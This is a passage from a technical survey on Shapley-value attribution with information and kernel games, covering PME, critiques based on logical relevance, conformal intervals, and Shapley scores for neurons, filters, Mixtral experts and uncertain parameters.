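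With two features, each gets a share of the total proportional to the loss from removing it. If Y = X1, removing X2 loses nothing, so X2 gets zero. Herin and colleagues use the formula's limit where a loss of zero would cause division by zero.

They prove that an input gets zero exactly when it belongs to the largest set of inputs that the output doesn't need. The proof assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, which rules out perfect copies. If Y = X1 + X2, and X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, the two methods divide the variance as follows:

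| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect | 29.8% | 50% | 20.3% |
| PME | 50% | 50% | 0% |

PME also changes how needed features share credit. Suppose Y = X1 + 3·X2 + X3, where every input has variance 1 and X2 and X3 are almost perfectly correlated. Shapley effects give X2 and X3 about 47% each, while PME gives X2 85% and X3 9%. The shares can change even when the features are independent. In the noisy switch, X1 and X2 get 75% and 25% under Shapley effects, but 67% and 33% under PME.

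Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. PME doesn't satisfy linearity, so results that depend on it, such as the MMD score being a sum of variance scores, don't apply to PME. Herin and colleagues suggest using both PME and Shapley effects. In the example with three inputs, PME shows that the model doesn't need X3, while the Shapley effect shows that X3 still carries information about the output.

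PME has been applied to variance, but the rule works for any game whose values are non-negative and never fall when a player joins. With the MMD game and a characteristic kernel, it could give zero to features that add no information about the whole distribution of Y, under similar conditions on the features. It can't replace the Shapley value in the information-gain game, because adding a feature there can lower the coalition's value.

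Someone who only wants to discard redundant features may not need to divide credit among them. Huang, Deb and Sen use their coefficient in a selection method that adds one feature at a time and stops automatically. They prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds a sufficient set of features given enough data. Such a search can still miss an XOR pair, because neither feature helps without the other.

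### Objections to the averaging itself

Some researchers argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining models, regardless of the details. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare the scores with a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if dropping any value from it would lose that guarantee.

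For some functions, irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values, relevant features score zero, and an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings can occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

In the noisy switch, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. At (1,1), X1 is irrelevant because X2 = 1 guarantees a prediction of 50%, but X1 scores 0.125 in the ordinary game, 0.094 in the information-gain game and −0.104 in the divergence game. It scores zero in the averaged-entropy game, but only because of this particular model. That game is the ordinary one with entropy as the output, so X1 would score 0.125 again if a model's entropy followed the same pattern as these predictions.

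*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such results partly to coalitions of features that should not count. At (1,1), the whole score of X1 does come from joining the empty coalition, because X1 adds nothing once X2 is known. Valuing coalitions differently changes the size of that contribution, but the average still includes it.

Relevant features can also score zero in several games at once. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the chance that Y = 1 be 50% at (1,1), 70% at (1,0) and (0,1), and 10% at (0,0). The average chance is also 50%, so the scores at (1,1) sum to zero in the ordinary, information-gain and divergence games. The two features play identical roles, so their scores must be equal and therefore both zero. Yet changing either feature would raise the chance to 70%, and only the two values together guarantee a prediction of 50%.

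This example uses only efficiency and symmetry, so the problem affects every local game whose total is zero at that input. The mutual-information and MMD games avoid it because their contributions are never negative and so can't cancel, but their values don't describe individual predictions.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* concludes that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed", but its examples prove only that the scores don't measure logical relevance. Logical relevance ignores probability. A set of feature values that makes a prediction 99.9% certain is treated the same as one that leaves it at even odds, because neither guarantees the prediction. The logical definition is better for someone who wants to know what guarantees a loan refusal, but it leaves out too much for someone who wants to know which facts are informative.

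Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue more broadly, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, that turning feature importance into a game introduces mathematical properties that people may not expect of an explanation. They also argue that the scores don't meet people's needs, except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. Information games partly address the mathematical objection, since a contribution measured in bits has a definite meaning. They are less help to people reading the explanation, because a loan applicant can't learn what to change from a number of bits.

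Watson and colleagues also cite *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a 2022 paper by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, alongside Huang and Marques-Silva. They conclude from the two papers that a large score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be important, and that a small score is no more reliable as a sign of unimportance. Part of this criticism depends on the coalition value. The ordinary game wrongly gives Z a score of zero, which the information-gain game corrects, and a score of exactly zero in the mutual-information game does establish irrelevance. However, all of these games still give credit to redundant features under conditional removal. Watson and colleagues say that the contributions they calculate have a clear meaning, but accept that averaging them over groups "muddies the waters somewhat".

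### An interval for the scores

In practice, estimated scores are almost never exactly zero, so one has to decide how close to zero a score must be to count as zero. Watson and colleagues propose a conformal interval for each feature. They split the data into two halves, train the model on one and calculate the feature's scores on the other. For a 90% interval, the limits are roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of these scores. If a new input comes from the same distribution, the feature's score for that input should fall inside the interval with probability at least 90%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

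The formula in the theorem falls slightly short of this guarantee because it rounds both positions up. With 1,000 scores, it gives the 51st and 951st smallest, and the coverage can be as low as 900/1,001, or 89.9%. Rounding the lower position down fixes the error, which is too small to matter with this much data. In the test on the modified Friedman benchmark, coverage ranged from 89.5% to 90.4% across the ten features and two models.

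A more serious limit is that the interval describes only the scores the program computes, which can be wrong if the uncertainty model is poor, the imputation is inaccurate or the program samples too few coalitions. If a model has failed to learn a feature's effect, that feature will have a narrow interval around zero. Watson and colleagues therefore call such an interval necessary but not sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative.

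The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. If a feature scores 1 bit for 4% of patients and almost nothing for the rest, its 90% interval can lie close to zero, although the feature is important for those 4%. The guarantee no longer applies if new inputs come from a different distribution, yet Watson and colleagues suggest using the scores to explain such shifts. They add that the intervals make little sense for images, because a given pixel doesn't have the same meaning in every image.

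Checking whether the interval contains zero is not a useful test of relevance either. In the ordinary and averaged-entropy games, each feature's scores average to zero over the population under conditional removal, so the interval will usually contain zero even for an important feature. In the Friedman test, all 20 intervals contained zero, including one from −4.31 to 2.20 for a feature that strongly affects the mean. Only the width of the interval separates relevant from irrelevant features, and the theorem doesn't specify how narrow it must be for a feature to count as irrelevant.

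## Can neurons and parameters be the players?

An input feature can be informative because it varies from one case to the next, but a trained weight has the same value for every input. Its entropy is therefore zero, and so are its mutual information and HSIC with any outcome. In an information or kernel game over the weights of a trained network, every coalition value would be zero, and so would every score.

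Such a game needs another source of variation. It can come from switching off parts of the network, treating the neurons' outputs as random because the inputs are random, or treating the weights themselves as uncertain. Only the games that switch units off have been tested extensively. The information and kernel games over activations and uncertain weights follow from the definitions, but most have not been tested directly.

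### Switching units off

In an ablation game, the players are parts of a network, and the value of a coalition S is how well the network performs when only the parts in S are working. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this game to image classifiers. The players are filters, units that each detect one pattern across an image. Ghorbani and Zou remove a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, which blocks the information passing through it but keeps the typical signal level for later layers. They don't retrain the network afterwards.

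The largest network tested, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, so the program estimates their Shapley values by adding filters in random orders, with two shortcuts. It counts a filter's contribution as zero when few other filters are present, because the network is useless at that point. It also stops sampling a filter once it is clear whether that filter belongs in the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation roughly tenfold.

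Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their scores with neuron conductance, a gradient-based method:

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before accuracy falls to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
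| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after removing harmful filters | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after removing filters that an attack exploits | 67% | 53.2% |

The third test used a gender classifier that was right for only 54.7% of black women. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised this to 81.9%. In the fourth test, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an attack with altered images from nearly 100% to 0.1%. However, an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack.

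These tests favour Neuron Shapley somewhat, because they remove filters the same way its coalition value does. Fixing many filters at their averages also puts the network in states that never occur in normal use, the objection Frye and colleagues raised against marginal removal.

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, used the network's loss as the coalition value to decide which units of a layer to delete. Their toy network outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10:

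½ max(0, x2 − x1) + ½ max(0, x1 − x2) + ½ max(0, x1 + x2)

Each term is one unit, and a fourth unit has no effect on the output. If both numbers are uniform, removing all the units raises the average squared error from 0 to 50. The Shapley values divide this increase into 6.25 for each of the first two units, 37.5 for the third and 0 for the fourth. Scores based on the size of the weights wrongly credit the fourth unit. Gradient-based scores are zero for all four units because the network makes no errors and its loss is flat.

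In a test on VGG16, a network for classifying small photographs, Ancona and colleagues removed the filters in each layer one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked. The loss rose by an average of 0.31 with their ranking, compared with 0.48 for a random order and between 0.47 and 0.56 for four other measures. Their ranking added twice the standard deviation of a filter's Shapley values across images to the mean, because some filters help with certain images and hurt with others. Its advantage shrank when more data were available to retrain the network after pruning. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) divides a similar total, the gap between the full network's performance and its performance with a whole layer removed.

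### Experts, attention heads and frozen filters

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended ablation games to outputs made of many numbers. In a network that generates faces, for example, each filter gets a separate score for every pixel. They also studied small networks that classify handwritten digits, with 200 neurons in the hidden layer. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 left accuracy at 50%. Dixit and colleagues use entropy only to describe how evenly the scores are spread over the neurons, not as a coalition value.

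The average size of a neuron's weights did not always predict the neuron's contribution. In networks of up to about 50 neurons trained without a penalty, the two were almost uncorrelated.

Their largest test was on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", which are blocks of neurons that a routing network chooses among. One expert in the first layer was important for every task. Removing it lowered the average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing all the other experts in that layer made little difference.

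Dixit and colleagues then tested the scores from simple arithmetic on school maths word problems, of which the model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced it to zero. This is useful evidence because the scores came from different problems. But removing only the five lowest-scoring experts already reduced accuracy by 4%, so a low score didn't guarantee that an expert was dispensable.

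*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses much smaller games inside a language model. The players are the query, key and value channels of an attention head, which moves information between words. A channel outside the coalition receives its signal from a contrasting prompt instead of an average, so the scores explain why the head behaves differently on the two prompts. Three players form only eight coalitions, so no sampling is necessary.

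In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) use Shapley values during training. A network that learns several tasks in turn tends to forget the earlier ones. After each task, their method freezes the filters with the highest values and leaves the others free to learn the next task.

They divided ImageNet into ten tasks. When the network had to infer which task an image came from, its accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 38.4% for the next best method that stores no old data. The paper's comparison of resource use gives 39.4% for what should be the same result, which would reduce the lead from 2.9 points to 1. The runner-up's accuracy varied by about 3.9 points across runs, so a lead of 1 point could easily be chance.

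When the network was told which task it was doing, the accuracies were 57.8% and 51.4%, and the Shapley method forgot nothing. Freezing explains this, because WSN, a competing method that freezes a differently chosen subnetwork, also forgot nothing. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the Shapley method reached 79.8% and WSN 64.0% when each task could use half of the network. This gap suggests that the choice of filters matters, but the two methods differ in more than Shapley averaging. A more direct test of the averaging would keep the rest of the procedure and rank filters by how much removing each one alone hurts performance.

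### Reading a loss in bits

Unlike accuracy, log loss can be interpreted in bits. An ablation score based on log loss is the number of bits saved in encoding the correct labels, but this is not necessarily an amount of information about them.

Let F_S be the probabilities that the network outputs when only the units in S are working. As with SAGE, the expected log loss is an entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities:

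H(Y | F_S) + E[ KL( p(Y | F_S) || F_S ) ]

The second term is zero if the network is calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives I(Y; F_S) minus this calibration error. The scores thus divide mutual information only if the calibration error is the same whichever units are ablated. Training may calibrate the full network, but the ablated networks are not trained, so their calibration error may differ.

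Suppose that Y is a fair bit and that the full network predicts it perfectly. With every unit fixed at its average, the network might assign Y = 1 a probability of 90% for every input. Its loss, and therefore the sum of the scores, would be 1.74 bits, although Y contains only one bit of information.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) divides a model's performance among spectral bands, or frequency ranges. It measures performance by expected log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed. It calls the result information gain, but that is accurate only under the same condition.

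### Activations as random variables

When the inputs to a network are random, so is the output of each neuron, its activation T_j. Two possible coalition values are

v(S) = I(Y; T_S) and v(S) = HSIC(T_S, Y)

The neurons take the place of the input features. In the first game, the contribution of neuron j is I(Y; T_j | T_S). In the second, the exact method from *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* applies, with one kernel factor for each neuron. As before, centring the kernels prevents pure noise from getting a negative score.

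Mutual information can fail to distinguish between neurons when activations are continuous. Different inputs then almost always produce different activations, so the activations identify the input, and with it the label, however hard the label would be to extract. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) explains this for whole layers. Even one neuron can identify the input if its output is different for every input in the dataset. If that is true of all n neurons, every non-empty group has the value H(Y), and every neuron gets a Shapley value of H(Y)/n regardless of what it does.

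Adding noise to the activations or rounding them avoids this. Ehrlich and colleagues train networks whose neurons have only four or eight possible outputs, so the rounding is part of the network. Rounding the outputs of an ordinary network after training also gives usable numbers, but they describe the rounded outputs rather than the signals the network passes on. HSIC works with continuous activations because its kernel assigns high similarity to nearby values, but the choice of kernel bandwidth then matters much as the choice of rounding does.

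The most similar published method may be *HINT* (2022), which scores neurons by how much they help to identify a concept. For each sampled group of neurons, it retrains a classifier to detect the concept while randomising the neurons outside the group. The scores therefore reflect what can be learned about the concept from the activations, whether or not the network uses that information.

### Information a network holds but doesn't use

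Suppose two neurons both equal a fair bit Y, and the network predicts Y from the first and ignores the second. In the activation game with mutual information, each neuron scores half a bit. If removing the first neuron leaves a prediction of 50%, then in an ablation game with log loss the first scores 1 bit and the second scores 0. This is the earlier example of a copied feature, with neurons in place of features.

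In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested how closely the information a neuron holds matches the information the network uses. They trained dozens of networks for each setting on three image datasets, reduced every neuron's output to two levels and measured its mutual information with the correct class. They then switched neurons off in order of their mutual information and recorded the classification errors.

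In a network trained on handwritten digits, switching off neurons across the whole network, starting with the least informative, did more damage than switching off neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer and detected general features, which the second layer combined into more class-specific ones. A neuron can therefore carry little information about the class by itself and still be essential to later neurons.

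Within a single layer, the ranking usually worked as hoped, at least in networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. The relationship was weak with sigmoid neurons and with batch normalisation, a method that rescales signals during training. Redundancy also limited it. In one layer of a network that classified small photographs, the researchers had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy its ability to classify, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

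Amjad and colleagues scored each neuron alone, and they point out that two neurons whose XOR is the class therefore each score zero. Shapley averaging would correct this by giving each neuron half a bit, but it would not show whether the next layer computes the XOR.

It also wouldn't make scores comparable across layers. A chain of ten neurons, one per layer, might pass a fair bit Y unchanged to the output. In the activation game, any one neuron is enough to determine Y, so each scores 0.1 bits. In the ablation game, the prediction falls to 50% if any neuron is missing, so each scores 0.1 bits. The scores are identical even though the neurons are copies of one another in the first game and complements in the second.

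Ehrlich and colleagues use partial information decomposition to distinguish such cases. They calculate how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the class. This average is 1 if all the information is available from single neurons, and close to 2 for an XOR of two neurons.

In networks trained on handwritten digits, this number fell during training and from each small hidden layer to the next. Information that at first required several neurons became available from fewer. Shapley values could fail to reflect this change because they add redundancy and synergy together. However, the full decomposition is practical only for layers of up to five neurons, and it describes only the information the neurons hold, so it doesn't show how later layers use that information.

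### Uncertain parameters

A parameter has an entropy if its value is uncertain, for example if it has a prior or posterior distribution (beliefs about its value before or after seeing data). This is usual in sensitivity analysis, where Da Veiga's players are the uncertain inputs of a simulation. If the network's input is fixed, the output Y varies with the parameters θ, and the variance, MMD and HSIC games apply unchanged with θ_S in place of X_S.

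The product Y = θ1θ2, where each parameter is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, is the XOR case again with signs in place of bits. Knowing one parameter leaves Y equally likely to be 1 or −1, while knowing both determines it. Each parameter alone therefore has value 0 and the pair has value 1, in both variance and bits, so each parameter scores one half. With the match-or-differ kernel for Y, the MMD total is 0.5 and the HSIC total is c²/2, where c is the weight in the earlier feature kernel. Both totals are also split equally between the two parameters.

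No published study seems to have used mutual information, MMD or HSIC as the coalition value in a Shapley game over neural-network parameters. The nearest work uses variance without Shapley averaging. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) analyses analog neural networks with more than 10,000 uncertain quantities and screens out those whose effect can't be distinguished from zero.

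They calculated first-order indices, which measure how much variance each quantity explains alone, because indices that include interactions need far more samples. For Y = θ1θ2, the first-order indices are both zero, so this method would discard both parameters. But if two weights have the same mean and independent noise with a standard deviation of 10% of that mean, their interaction accounts for only 0.5% of their product's variance. First-order indices may therefore be adequate for small errors around trained weights, but not for a broad prior. When interactions matter, *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives unbiased estimates of every variable's Shapley effect at once.

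Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, are easier to vary. In *Which Hyperparameters Matter?*, Aung, Shin and colleagues (2026) divide the variance in accuracy and training time among settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Their image classifier has eight such players, with 384 combinations of settings. They train each combination only once, so the eight hyperparameters account for all the variance in the recorded results, and their scores include differences caused by chance in training.

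Scores for uncertain parameters measure how much someone would learn about the output from knowing a parameter's value, not how much the network relies on that parameter. A weight whose value is known exactly scores zero, even if the network would fail without it.

Data can also remove uncertainty about the output without removing uncertainty about the parameters. If an observation shows that θ1θ2 = 1, the two parameters must be equal, but each is still equally likely to be 1 or −1. The output no longer varies, so both parameters score zero.

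Larger networks have a similar ambiguity, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, leaves the predictions the same. If the prior treats the neurons alike, so does the exact posterior. In a game where each neuron's weights form one player, all the neurons in that layer then get equal scores. Approximate posteriors that stay close to one trained network avoid this, but the scores depend on how widely they let each weight vary.
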